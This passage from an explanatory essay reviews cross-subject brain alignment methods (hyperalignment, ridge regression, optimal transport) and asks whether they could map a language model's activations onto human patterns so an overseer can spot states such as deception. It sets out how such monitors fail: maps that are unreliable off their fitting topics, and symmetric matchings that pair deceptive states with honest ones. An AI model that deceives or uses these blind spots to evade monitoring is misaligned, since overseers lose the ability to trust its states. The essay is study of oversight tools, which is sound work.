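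To test whether a broad map still needs an example of everything, Haxby and colleagues removed every moment of the film in which a monkey, dog, insect or bird appeared, along with the following 30 seconds, because blood oxygen responds late. When they fitted the maps again, accuracy went from 64.8% to 65.0% for faces and objects and from 67.6% to 67.1% for animals, so the maps could place a mallard correctly without any bird in the fitting data.

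Together, these results suggest that the fitting stimuli have to vary along the features from which categories are built, but don't need to include every category. A film with no birds still has people, bodies in motion, textures, and round and angular things, and the response pattern for a bird is presumably a mixture of the responses to such features. But the cut was mild, since it removed only some animals and left a film that showed much of the visual world. The remaining footage presumably included the film's many snakes, which were not on the list.

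With an AI model, prompts would take the place of film scenes. If researchers fitted a map between people and a language model using several thousand trivia questions, the map might do very well on new trivia questions but place the model's activations almost at random when the model was negotiating or misleading someone. An orthogonal map sends every vector to some point in the common space, and every point has a nearest human pattern, so an overseer would still get an answer and could not tell from the output that it was unreliable.

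Adding more prompts would help only if they differed from one another. A layer of a large language model can have thousands of units, and determining a rotation of all of them requires at least that many prompts that differ in independent ways. Fewer would be enough if the information that people and the model share occupies a small part of the layer, just as 35 dimensions were enough for the film. People would also have to take in the same prompts inside a scanner, which limits the number of prompts far more than the model does. Haxby and colleagues found that the best accuracy for the human region alone required about 85 minutes of film.

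The animal experiment suggests a way to test whether the map works on topics that weren't used to fit it. Researchers could remove every prompt that involves deception, fit the map on the rest, and check whether it still places deceptive cases near the matching human patterns. If it did, they would have some reason to trust the map on topics they hadn't thought to include. Otherwise, they would know that it is valid only for the topics used to fit it.

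### Results for the whole cortex

The 2011 experiments covered one visual region. Guntupalli and colleagues extended the test to the whole cortex with 11 people who had watched the same film. They first measured how well a location's connections in one person's brain correlated with the average of everyone else's at the same location. Across 24 regions involved in vision, hearing, social cognition and other functions, maps derived from connections raised the average correlation from 0.15 to 0.67, and maps derived from responses to the film raised it to 0.58.

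Averaging or blurring the data could also raise a correlation, so Guntupalli and colleagues tested how spatially precise the match was. They compared each location in one person with a location 3 millimetres away in the others. With anatomical alignment, this shift lowered the correlation by only 0.005, so neighbouring voxels were hardly distinguishable. After hyperalignment, the same shift lowered it by 0.21. Blurring would have made neighbouring voxels harder to distinguish, so the gain must come from matching fine detail.

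The result also held for people who were resting in the scanner. In 20 participants from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.66, even though the starting point was a more refined kind of surface matching. Two sessions from the same person agreed at only 0.64, so 19 other people's data predicted a person's connections at least as well as a separate scan of that person did. This partly reflects the noise in short scans. Each session lasted under 15 minutes, and an average over many well-aligned people can be a better predictor than a single session that short.

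Identifying film segments was much harder at this scale. Guntupalli and colleagues used 15-second segments and one small disc of cortex at a time. Average accuracy across the regions was 1.0% with anatomical alignment, 10.4% with connectivity maps and 13.7% with response maps. In their 2020 review, Haxby and colleagues put chance below 0.1% for an earlier whole-cortex test of this sort. By that measure, 13.7% is more than a hundred times better than guessing, though the classifier was still wrong about six times in seven.

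This average is lower than the 70.6% reported in 2011 mostly because the tests differed. The earlier study pooled the 1,000 best voxels from both sides of a visual region, while this average includes small patches of cortex that have little to do with vision. Still, the low average is a reason to doubt that a single mental state can be read reliably from a single part of the brain. Hyperalignment makes weak local evidence comparable across people, but a reliable answer still requires combining a lot of that evidence.

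Agreement on representational geometry was also modest. Guntupalli and colleagues calculated the similarity of every pair of moments in the film, more than 800,000 pairs, and correlated each person's values with other people's. The average correlation rose from 0.21 with anatomical alignment to 0.32 with response maps. A correlation of 0.32 means the group's geometry accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in one person's. Noise and real differences between people both contribute to the rest.

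Hyperalignment helped less with coarse patterns. The Human Connectome Project also has maps of which brain areas become active during simple tasks, such as gambling or moving a hand. These maps already correlated at 0.58 between people, and hyperalignment raised the correlation to 0.65.

How well a region aligns also depends on what people did in the scanner. Wang, Datta and Lindquist (2021), in *Bayesian Functional Registration of fMRI Activation Maps*, object that hyperalignment can require a film of up to two hours, and that a film suits the parts of the brain that handle sight and sound better than prefrontal cortex or the limbic areas involved in emotion. They expect connectivity methods to do better in limbic areas and worse on objects and meanings. They added that nobody had yet tested either approach on structures below the cortex, or on pain and emotion. The connectivity results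 above weaken this objection somewhat, since agreement between people improved in every region that Guntupalli and colleagues examined, including those for social and other higher functions. However, similar connections do not guarantee similar responses. The evidence so far is much better for concepts such as lemurs than for intentions, which an overseer would care about more.

### Comparisons with other alignment methods

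The studies described so far come from the group that invented hyperalignment, and they mainly compare it with anatomical alignment, a weak baseline. Other groups have since compared several functional alignment methods with one another.

Such comparisons depend on the measure. Some alignment methods smooth the data as a side effect, which makes two brains look more alike whether or not the method has matched them properly. A method can therefore raise the correlation between people without making their brain activity easier to decode. Classification is less sensitive to this, so benchmarks increasingly rely on it. One such benchmark, published by Thomas Bazeille and colleagues in 2021, showed that dividing the cortex into parcels that don't overlap gives more accurate decoding than overlapping searchlights do, according to Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026) in *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware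 Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding*.

Barbarant and colleagues introduce SpectralOT, which matches each location in one brain to a weighted set of locations in another, rather than rotating patterns. It favours pairs that respond alike and lie in roughly the same part of the cortex. The researchers compare it with FUGW, an older and much slower method of the same type, and with ProMises, the version of hyperalignment that biases the rotation towards nearby voxels.

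In one test, three people looked at photographs of objects from 27 categories. Barbarant and colleagues trained a classifier on one person's data, aligned another person's data to it, and measured how often the classifier named the right category. If the categories were equally common, guessing would be right about 3.7% of the time.

| Alignment method | Average accuracy over six pairings |
|---|---|
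| SpectralOT | 14.0% |
| Anatomical alignment | 12.1% |
| FUGW | 10.8% |
| ProMises | 7.5% |

Two of the three functional methods did worse than anatomical alignment. However, the six pairings involved only three people, and all the methods used the same fixed balance between function and anatomy, which may have suited some better than others. In a larger test with 13 people and a language task, SpectralOT and FUGW both beat anatomical alignment and did not differ significantly from each other. Barbarant and colleagues left ProMises out of that test because it had done so poorly before.

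Their explanation for the poor result again involves narrow coverage. The fast version of ProMises uses the shortcut from the previous section, which reduces each brain's data to as many dimensions as there are stimuli. A new pattern can have a component outside those dimensions, and the map removes it. In one of their experiments, the alignment data consisted of 40 brain maps, so the fitted map could preserve at most 40 dimensions of any later data. The shortcut is harmless only if the responses to the fitting stimuli span the patterns the researchers want to transfer.

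The benchmark did not include searchlight or parcel-based hyperalignment, so it does not show how those would rank. It does show that functional alignment can be worse than simply lining up the folds of the brain when there are too few stimuli or the settings are unsuitable.

### Decoding images from a new person's brain

Since about 2023, researchers have been able to turn brain activity into recognisable pictures of what a person is looking at. They fit a model that predicts a description of the image from fMRI data, then pass the description to an image generator. Fitting the model takes a lot of data, and much of this work relies on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which took up to 40 hours of scanning per person. If people share a common space, a decoder trained on one person should work for another after a much shorter scan.

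In *Through their eyes*, Ferrante, Boccato and colleagues (2024) tried this with four people from that dataset. They trained a decoder on one person's responses to 8,859 images. They then mapped each of the other three people's responses onto the first person's, using up to 952 images that all four had seen. With anatomical alignment, the decoder scored barely above chance. Hyperalignment worked well, and ridge regression worked best. Ridge regression predicts each of the first person's voxels as a weighted sum of the other person's voxels. With ridge regression and all 952 images, the decoder came close to its accuracy on the first person. Since the shared images are about a tenth of what each person saw, Ferrante and colleagues estimate that alignment could cut scanning time by 90%.

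Ferrante and colleagues calculated these scores on the same 952 shared images they used to fit the maps. The decoder had never encountered those images, but the maps had already matched two people's responses to them. A flexible map can benefit more from this overlap than a rotation can, so ridge regression's lead over hyperalignment is less certain than it looks. Only 30 images were new to both the decoder and the maps, and Ferrante and colleagues used those for comparison by eye. The results with fewer fitting images are more convincing because most of the test images were then new to the maps. Ridge regression still beat chance with about 95 fitting images. Van Uden and colleagues avoided the overlap by fitting their maps on three of four film sessions and testing on the fourth.

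The same study also applied the decoder to people in two other datasets. Three people in BOLD5000 had seen 1,000 of the same images in a weaker scanner. On a measure taken before the image generator adds anything, where chance is 50%, the borrowed decoder averaged 73.5% and decoders trained on these people's own data averaged 70.9%, although the personal decoders did better on most measures of the finished pictures. The other dataset, THINGS, had no images in common with the first, so Ferrante and colleagues paired each image with one of similar meaning. The borrowed decoder then averaged only 63.2%, against 80.9% for the personal ones. Loose pairing is a likely cause of this gap, although the datasets also differ in other ways. If so, researchers who align people with an AI model should give both exactly the same material rather than paraphrases.

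More recent systems are designed to need as little data as possible from a new person. *Duala* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a decoder trained on several people and adapts it to the new person with a single one-hour session. The new person doesn't need to see the same pictures as the others, because the system ties each person's brain activity to a description of the image. *ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses no functional data from the new person. It is trained on seven people, with a penalty on any feature that reveals whose brain it came from, in the hope that the remaining features will apply to an eighth.

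One common score uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to check whether the reconstruction is closer to the picture the person saw than to another picture. Chance is again 50%. The table below includes two earlier decoders, MindEye2 and MindTuner.

| Scanning time for the new person | System | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | ZEBRA | 71.5% |
| 1 hour | MindEye2 | 79.2% |
| 1 hour | MindTuner | 83.5% |
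| 1 hour | Duala | 83.5% |
| 40 hours | MindTuner | 93.8% |

The first hour of scanning therefore improves accuracy about as much as the following 39. People share some structure without any individual fitting, but it is coarse. ZEBRA's reconstructions often have roughly the right layout but the wrong object, especially when the object is rare. In a test on one participant, adding people to the training set raised the score from 63.7% with four subjects to 72.3% with seven, with no sign of levelling off.

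Duala's advantage over earlier one-hour systems is clearer when the task is to pick out the brain response to a given image. Li and colleagues report 81.1% accuracy for Duala, 76.0% for MindTuner and 57.4% for MindEye2. Duala's average covers large differences between people, from about 91% for two participants to about 71% for the other two, with the same method and amount of scanning.

All three studies report their main results for the same four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Those four completed all its sessions, which suggests that they were unusually patient and probably good at keeping still. Accuracy is likely to be lower for someone who moves around during a single hour of scanning.

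## How flexible the map between two systems should be

When Ferrante and colleagues moved an image decoder from one person to another, ridge regression worked better than hyperalignment. Hyperalignment can only rotate a cloud of pattern vectors, whereas ridge regression can also stretch, squash and shear it. This extra freedom improves the fit to the stimuli used for fitting, but it makes a good fit weaker evidence that the two systems were already alike. That matters little between two people, because their brains have the same general design. But nobody knows in advance how much a brain and a language model have in common, so what a successful match between them would mean depends heavily on the choice of map.

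### From one-to-one matching to nonlinear maps

The options form a ladder from strict to flexible:

| Map | What it leaves unchanged | What a good fit on new stimuli shows |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching of units | Every unit's responses; only the order of the units changes | Single units in the two systems do similar jobs |
| Rotation | All distances and angles between pattern vectors | The two systems have the same geometry |
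| Regularised linear map | Nothing exactly, but a penalty discourages extreme distortions | Strong signals in one system predict the other |
| Unrestricted linear map | Straight lines and, if the map is reversible, the number of dimensions | Weighted sums of one system's units predict the other |
| Nonlinear map | Possibly nothing geometric | One system contains enough information to compute the other's responses |

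*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, sorts similarity measures in much the same way, by which transformations leave the score unchanged.

One-to-one matching reorders the units of one system so that each lines up with a similar unit in the other, which requires both systems to have the same number of units. The reordering matrix has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. This makes it orthogonal, so one-to-one matching is a very restricted kind of rotation. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) notes that it is usually too strict even for two artificial networks.

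*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removed the requirement that both systems have the same number of units. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. The method treats each unit in one system as a warehouse that ships its stock to the units of the other, and shipping costs more between units whose responses to the stimuli differ more. A unit may split its stock among several partners, but every unit has to send or receive its full share. The method finds the matching between units, but both systems still need corresponding stimuli.

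The rule about full shares matters when one system is much larger. Suppose that networks X and Y have nothing in common, and that a bigger network Z contains a copy of every unit in both. If each unit is paired with its best partner, X and Y both match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each a score of 50%, because half of Z's units have no good partner in X, and the other half have none in Y. A large language model has so many units that a measure without this rule could match almost anything to one of them.

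An unrestricted linear map predicts each unit of one system as a weighted sum of the other's units, with no limits on the weights. Christiano and colleagues imagined a translator that turns a record of every point in space into "the diamond is in the vault". A linear map could do this by adding up the values for the points inside the vault and giving all other points zero weight.

Nonlinear maps can be more flexible than linear ones. *Supervised Hyperalignment for multi-subject fMRI data alignment* (Yousefnezhad, Selvitella and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of hyperalignment that passes each person's data through a neural network before aligning it. But a flexible enough map can compute a concept that is absent from the system being mapped, which could mislead an overseer. A good image classifier is a nonlinear map from pixels to the label "cat", but its accuracy doesn't show that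 the pixels contain the concept of a cat. Likewise, a nonlinear map that detected deception from a model's activations might have computed it from raw facts that the model never combined.

### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

Let A and B be the two systems' data, with one row per stimulus. A perfect rotation from B to A exists only if every inner product is the same in both systems. The inner product of two pattern vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the first example, the inner product of the responses to the two faces is 10 × 10 + 5 × 0 = 100 for Ana and 2 × 6 + 11 × 8 = 100 for Ben. The matrices AAᵀ and BBᵀ list the inner products for all pairs of stimuli.

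An orthogonal matrix R with BR = A exists exactly when AAᵀ = BBᵀ. If BR = A, then AAᵀ = BRRᵀBᵀ = BBᵀ, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Conversely, if AAᵀ = BBᵀ, then A and B have singular value decompositions A = USVᵀ and B = USWᵀ with the same U and S, so R = WVᵀ is orthogonal and BR = A. A perfect fit by rotation is therefore a demanding result, because it requires the two systems to have the same inner products, and so the same lengths, angles and distances.

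A linear map can fit perfectly and still be worthless as evidence that two systems are alike. Suppose B responds to a face with (1, 0) and to a house with (0, 1), while A's responses are random numbers, say (3, −7) and (4, 2). The matrix whose rows are (3, −7) and (4, 2) turns B's patterns into A's exactly, and a matrix built the same way would work for any other numbers. A rotation could do this only if A's patterns also had length 1 and were at right angles to each other.

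A linear map can turn B's patterns into A's exactly whenever B has at least as many dimensions as there are stimuli and none of its patterns is a weighted sum of the others. One such map is L = Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹A, since BL = A. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) recall in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a similarity measure ignoring every reversible linear transformation generally cannot distinguish any two systems when both have at least as many dimensions as stimuli.

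With 1,000 dimensions, a linear map has 1,000,000 adjustable weights and a rotation has 499,500 adjustable angles. This factor of two understates the difference in flexibility. Responses to 1,000 stimuli consist of 1,000,000 numbers, and the linear map has enough weights to match them all. The rotation has 500,500 too few. That is also the number of inner products among 1,000 patterns, counting each pattern with itself, and a rotation cannot change any of these inner products.

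Testing the map on new stimuli shows whether it captures a real relationship between the systems or only fits the original data. In the small example, if B responds to a shoe with (1, 1), the linear map predicts that A will respond with (7, −5). If A's responses are random, this prediction is no better than a guess.

Rotations need the same check, because random vectors of similar length are nearly at right angles to one another in many dimensions. With ten stimuli and 1,000 dimensions, any two sets of such random patterns have almost the same inner products, so a rotation will fit one to the other almost perfectly. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) describe a related result: a common measure that compares inner products directly gives high scores to unrelated random matrices when there are many dimensions. They doubt that this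 explains similarities between real AI models, whose activations are far from random.

Testing on new stimuli doesn't entirely remove the advantage of a flexible map. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tested maps on artificial data in which the true correlation between two 64-dimensional systems was known. The maps were fitted to 50,000 points and scored on separate ones. Rotations recovered the true correlation almost exactly, with an average error of −0.004. Maps that could also rescale each dimension overstated it by 0.038, and full linear maps by 0.063. When the true correlation was 0.1, the full linear map gave 0.151.

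Fitting to noise can hardly explain the excess, because there are so many points and so few dimensions. More likely, the excess arises because a linear map can shrink the dimensions in which the systems disagree, so the score mostly reflects the dimensions in which they agree. The excess is small here, but it would matter if the claimed similarity between people and an AI model were also small.

### What has worked with brains

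Brain researchers have tried maps both stricter and more flexible than a rotation. The best-known of the more flexible maps is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for weighted sums of one person's voxels that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of another's. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) shows that this amounts to whitening each person's data and then rotating them. Whitening rescales the data until they vary equally in every direction. After whitening, a direction that held 1% of the original variation, much of it noise, counts as much as the strongest one.

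Yousefnezhad and colleagues give a formula that covers both methods. Each looks for maps that make people's transformed data agree as well as possible, subject to the condition

RᵀCR = I

for each person's map R. If C is the identity matrix, R has to be orthogonal, and the method is hyperalignment. If C is XᵀX, where X is the person's data, the method is CCA. Regularised CCA lies in between, with C = XᵀX + εI. The larger the constant ε, the closer the map comes to a rotation, apart from an overall change of scale.

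In their 2020 review, Haxby and colleagues report that maps which mostly preserve geometry tend to work better on new data than maps which don't, such as plain CCA. But they also found that regularised CCA with a small departure from orthogonality classified patterns across people better than a strict rotation. Both findings make sense if people's geometries are similar but not identical, because a little stretching would then correct real differences, while a lot would fit noise. If a model's geometry differs from the human one by more than people's geometries differ from each other, the best amount of stretching will be larger, and finding it would take more stimuli.

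Ridge regression instead limits a linear map by penalizing its squared weights, which gives the solution L = (BᵀB + λI)⁻¹BᵀA. Increasing λ shrinks the weights towards zero rather than towards a rotation, so the map does not preserve distances in general. The weights shrink most in the directions where B varies least, so the map relies less on weak signals, which protects it from noise.

Another way to limit a map is to reduce the number of dimensions it maps to. The shared response model assumes that people share only k dimensions, where the researcher chooses k. Each person's map is then a matrix with one row per voxel and k columns, which are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. With 1,000 voxels and 50 shared dimensions, the map has 48,725 adjustable numbers, about a tenth as many as a full rotation.

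The shared response model distorts each person's geometry by dropping everything outside the k dimensions. Haxby and colleagues think this filters out noise and reduces overfitting. Andreella and colleagues agree that the method classifies more accurately than hyperalignment and copes better with large datasets, but they object that its maps are not unique and that the aligned data no longer have a clear place on the cortex. An overseer would also object that the dropped part contains whatever the group does not share, which in a comparison with an AI model could include the model's least human thoughts.

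Anatomy can also constrain the map. ProMises still allows only rotations, but it favours those that combine nearby voxels. It expresses this preference as a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rotation is before looking at the data. Under this prior, the most likely rotation leaves every voxel where it is. Andreella and colleagues found that ProMises improved classification between people in four fMRI studies, but it did badly in the later benchmark by Barbarant and colleagues.

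Optimal transport also keeps the map anatomically plausible when it penalizes matches between distant places on the cortex, as in SpectralOT, the method that did best in that benchmark. The weights in a transport plan are never negative, so each aligned voxel is a weighted average of the other person's voxels. A rotation may subtract one voxel from another, which can be useful mathematically but is hard to interpret as a correspondence between pieces of tissue.

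None of these anatomical constraints carries over directly to an AI model, because a unit in a language model has no location that corresponds to a place on the cortex. Researchers would have to rely on penalties, few dimensions and a wide range of stimuli to constrain the map.

### What looser maps overlook in artificial networks

Artificial networks allow cleaner comparisons, because researchers know how each one was built. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) grouped 35 vision models, all trained on the same collection of images, into families by design and training method. It then tested how well each similarity measure separated the families, using a score called d′. This is the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity across them, divided by the typical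 spread of the values.

| Map behind the measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| Soft matching of units | 3.59 |
| Rotation | 2.96 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 2.09 |
| CCA (two variants) | 1.55 and 1.02 |

Looser maps made all the models look more alike. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used responses from four people to separate ten visual regions of the brain. They left CCA out of that test because, with so many voxels and only 1,000 images, its scores were too high everywhere. Strictness doesn't fully explain the results. Comparing tables of distances directly, with no fitted map, gave a d′ of 3.95, although this method ignores rotations just as Procrustes does.

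Linear maps may score low because they are too flexible, or because the information they pick up is common to all the models and only its arrangement differs from family to family. Wu and colleagues leave this open. The second possibility would be good news for an overseer, because a translator needs to find what systems have in common and doesn't need to tell them apart.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, measured how much each degree of freedom gains. They took pairs of models with the same design and training data but different random starting points, and fitted one to the other. The errors below are fractions of the overall width of the cloud of activations:

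| Pair of models | One-to-one matching | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (a small language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 (an image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

In both pairs, most of the improvement came from allowing a rotation, and fairly little came from allowing a general linear map. Nelson and colleagues also prove that for a broad class of models, retraining should reproduce the internal activations up to a rotation, with an error that depends on how much the later layers distort distances. This supports using rotations between copies of one model, but it doesn't guarantee that a rotation is enough between a brain and a language model, which learned from different data in different ways.

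Linear maps can also work better in one direction than in the other, whereas a rotation can always be reversed with its transpose. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports this imbalance between AI models and brains. The imbalance shrank when training shaped the models' geometry, mainly because brain activity then predicted the models better. An overseer would map from the model to the brain, and a map that works only in that direction could leave much of the model unexplained.

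### Single units or geometry

Hyperalignment treats geometry as primary and the response profile of any single location as "mutable and secondary", in the words of Haxby and colleagues. This is hard to dispute for voxels, because the scanner's grid sets their boundaries, and shifting the grid by half a voxel would change which neurons each voxel contains. But because each voxel pools so many neurons, fMRI cannot show whether the neurons themselves have consistent functions.

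*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological constraints can shape single neurons so strongly that their responses reveal the brain's algorithm. Its examples include neurons in prefrontal cortex that respond to progress through a task, or to an abstract operation such as reversing a sequence. The paper does not claim that studying single neurons is the only way to find an algorithm.

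In artificial networks there is a mathematical reason to pay attention to single units. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each unit separately, which replaces negative values with zero. It turns the pattern (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) by a quarter-turn first gives (−1, −3), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later step can recover the 3. The computation in such a layer therefore depends on its axes, which researchers call privileged axes.

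Khosla and Williams tested whether networks converge on the same axes. They trained image classifiers from different random starting points, matched their units, then gradually rotated one network's activations and matched them again. The match got steadily worse with rotation, whereas rotation would have made no difference if the axes were arbitrary. This happened in both early and late layers, and even between networks with different designs or training images. The matches were better than chance but far from perfect.

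They also show that Procrustes analysis can miss differences between individual units because it ignores rotations. In the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, many of the 64 filters detect edges at particular angles, much like neurons in the visual cortex. After a random rotation, hardly any of them look like edge detectors, but Procrustes analysis still treats the original and rotated layers as identical.

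*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers an explanation for shared axes. Suppose a linear map relates two networks both before and after the ReLU step. Each unit puts a kink in its network's response where the unit's value crosses zero. A linear map can't remove a kink, so every kink in one network must have a counterpart in the other, and the units must match one to one, apart from their scale.

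The argument applies only to units that the task requires. If a task needs at least 800 of a layer's 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of the layer's units match. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that on hard enough tasks the choice of map hardly matters, because a match under a loose map implies a match under a strict one. But the results of Wu and colleagues and of Nelson and colleagues show that the choice matters a good deal for the networks they tested, presumably because those networks have more units than they need and agree only roughly.

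Units that match between two systems are not necessarily meaningful to people. In 2023, the standard view was that single neurons are poor units for human understanding. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a larger set of simpler features.

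More recent evidence is more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons describe its computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They used this finding to build a method that traces circuits, the sets of connected units behind a particular behaviour, directly through the neurons.

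If single neurons are useful units of description, rotating the data into a common space discards useful labels. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random rotation spreads a single neuron over all the axes, with a typical weight of about 0.03 on each. Anyone who has kept the rotation matrix can reverse the rotation and recover the neuron. But the fitting procedure does not use the neuron's identity to match the systems, and if researchers then drop dimensions, they may permanently lose part of the neuron's signal.

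An overseer could keep both kinds of information by using the common space to find which human patterns a model's state resembles, then mapping the relevant direction back to see which neurons produce it. The case for neurons also holds only for layers where a function acts on each unit separately. Researchers often read a language model from its residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. No such function acts on the stream's individual entries, so there is less reason to expect its axes to mean anything.

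### Stating which maps count as equivalent

Much work on AI models assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Yao and colleagues argue that this is a family of claims, because researchers rarely state which transformations they regard as changing only the description of a model. If only rotations count, then distances and angles are facts about the model. Allowing any reversible linear map leaves only weaker facts, such as whether a weighted sum can read out a concept.

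The distinction affects everyday methods. Researchers may detect a concept with a probe, a set of weights that they multiply by the activations, or produce it by adding a steering vector to the activations. If both are (1, 1), they point the same way. If the scale of the first unit is then doubled, the steering vector becomes (2, 1), but the probe has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings as before. The cosine of the angle between them drops from 1 to 0.8. Whether the two directions coincide therefore depends on the scale of the units.

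Researchers aren't entirely free to choose how flexible the map should be. In the attention layers of a language model, vectors called queries affect the output only through their products with other vectors called keys. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys therefore doesn't change the model's output, and more general transformations that also preserve the output can change the angles between queries. Yao and colleagues conclude that distances and angles measured among these vectors are not properties of the function the model computes. The same transformations don't change the residual stream, so it is safer to compare geometries there.

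One objection is that an overseer monitors one particular network, which has its own particular angles. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that findings about those angles apply only to that network until someone shows that they also hold after retraining. An overseer might accept that limit and fit a new map for each new version of the model.

The same discipline applies to a map between people and a model. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a study in which most vision models matched human similarity judgments poorly until the researchers fitted a linear map, which closed much of the gap. The closer match shows that the models contained the relevant information, but not that they had arranged it as people do. If an overseer used such a map and reported that a model's idea of borrowing was unusually close to the human idea of theft, the map itself could have changed that distance.

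## Alignment without shared stimuli

Every method described so far requires pairs of corresponding pattern vectors. Hyperalignment usually gets these pairs from a film that everyone watched, while connectivity hyperalignment gets them from anatomy. Researchers could often get pairs for an AI model too, by giving people and the model the same text. But during a long programming task, a model may enter states that no stimulus would produce in a person, and nobody knows which human states, if any, to pair them with.

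Pairing responses by stimulus also assumes part of what an overseer wants to find out. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston et al., 2025) points out that the same stimulus may not evoke the same experience in everyone. Similarly, a researcher who pairs a model's activations for the word "honest" with people's responses to that word assumes that the two correspond.

The alternative is to match two systems using only the relations between concepts within each one. In most people's concepts, "wolf" lies close to "dog" and far from "teapot". If a model has three unlabelled vectors arranged the same way, the odd one out is probably the teapot, though the arrangement may not show which of the others is the dog. Muttenthaler and colleagues credit Goldstone and Rogosky with a 2002 method that matched two systems of concepts without any known pairs. They also cite later evidence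 that natural environments give everyday concepts enough structure for this to work.

### Matching items by their distances

Gromov-Wasserstein matching turns this idea into a calculation. Like soft matching in the previous section, it uses optimal transport, but it doesn't need responses to the same stimuli. It compares the distances within one system with the distances within the other. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, which applied the method to judgments about materials, writes the objective as

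min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the first system, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in the second. Γᵢₖ is the share of item i that the method assigns to item k, and every item has a fixed total to share out. A term is large when the method matches i with k and j with l although the two distances differ. No term compares an item in one system directly with an item in the other, so the systems can have different numbers of dimensions.

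Suppose Ben's three pattern vectors from the first example had no labels. The distances between them are 5, 10 and 11.2, the same as Ana's, and only one matching makes all three distances agree. Swapping the two faces gives a total squared error of 2.8 over the three pairs, whereas swapping face A with the house gives 50. Because confusing similar items adds little error, with noisy data the method will often find the right category but the wrong item. In the study of materials, people's visual judgments and verbal descriptions matched by broad category but not item by item.

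The method has a more basic weakness when the arrangement is symmetrical. Imagine a system with four concepts at the corners of a square with sides of length 6. One axis runs from animal to vehicle and the other from small to large:

| Concept | Animal to vehicle | Small to large |
|---|---|---|
| Kitten | 0 | 0 |
| Toy car | 6 | 0 |
| Lorry | 6 | 6 |
| Lion | 0 | 6 |

If a second system has the same square without labels, there are 24 ways to match the corners. Eight of them preserve every distance, namely the four rotations (counting the one that leaves the square unchanged) and the four reflections. One reflection matches the kitten with the lion and the toy car with the lorry. It has zero error even though it swaps small and large. If the second axis ran from honest to deceptive, a match with zero error could pair every deceptive state with an honest one.

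A fifth concept can rule out the wrong matchings. "Sled dog" could go at (1, 2), since it is slightly vehicle-like and smaller than a lion. Its distances to the four corners, in the order of the table, are 2.2, 5.4, 6.4 and 4.1. These are all different, so only the correct matching now preserves every distance. The fifth point must not lie on any of the square's lines of symmetry. It would leave all eight matchings in place at the centre, where the lines cross, and two anywhere else on a line.

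Known pairs also help. In the original square, one known pair reduces the eight matchings to two, and a second pair at a neighbouring corner leaves only one. An overseer who knew a few correspondences for certain could rule out many wrong matches. But real data are noisy, and if a structure is only slightly asymmetric, its mirror image may fit almost as well as the correct matching.

Finding the best match is also hard. With 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ one-to-one matchings. A search can stop at one that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. The usual remedy is to run the search many times from different starting guesses and keep the solution with the lowest error.

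### Translating between text models

Text embeddings are vectors that summarise the meaning of a sentence or passage, which search systems use to find texts on similar subjects. Two embedding models usually produce vectors that look unrelated, even for the same sentence. If both models have embedded the same set of sentences, standard methods can use the paired vectors to find a map between the models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a map without any such pairs. They were concerned about the security risk from an attacker who obtains a database of vectors from an unknown model but has neither the texts nor the model.

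Their method, vec2vec, trains neural networks to carry vectors from each model into a shared space and out into the other model's space. Other networks, called discriminators, try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them. This gives the translated cloud of vectors the right overall shape, but a translator could achieve that and still put each text in the wrong place. Jha and colleagues therefore add penalties that encourage two further properties:

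- Translating a vector into the other space and back should return it to where it started.
- The inner products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

In a test on one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when they removed either penalty.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages per model, none shared between models, then tested it on new passages in batches of 8,192. For all 20 ordered pairings of five models, the translated vector was closest to the right passage's vector at least 82% of the time. Six pairings were easy because the models had the same basic design and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14, Gromov-Wasserstein matching failed completely, even though it had vectors for the same passages from both models.

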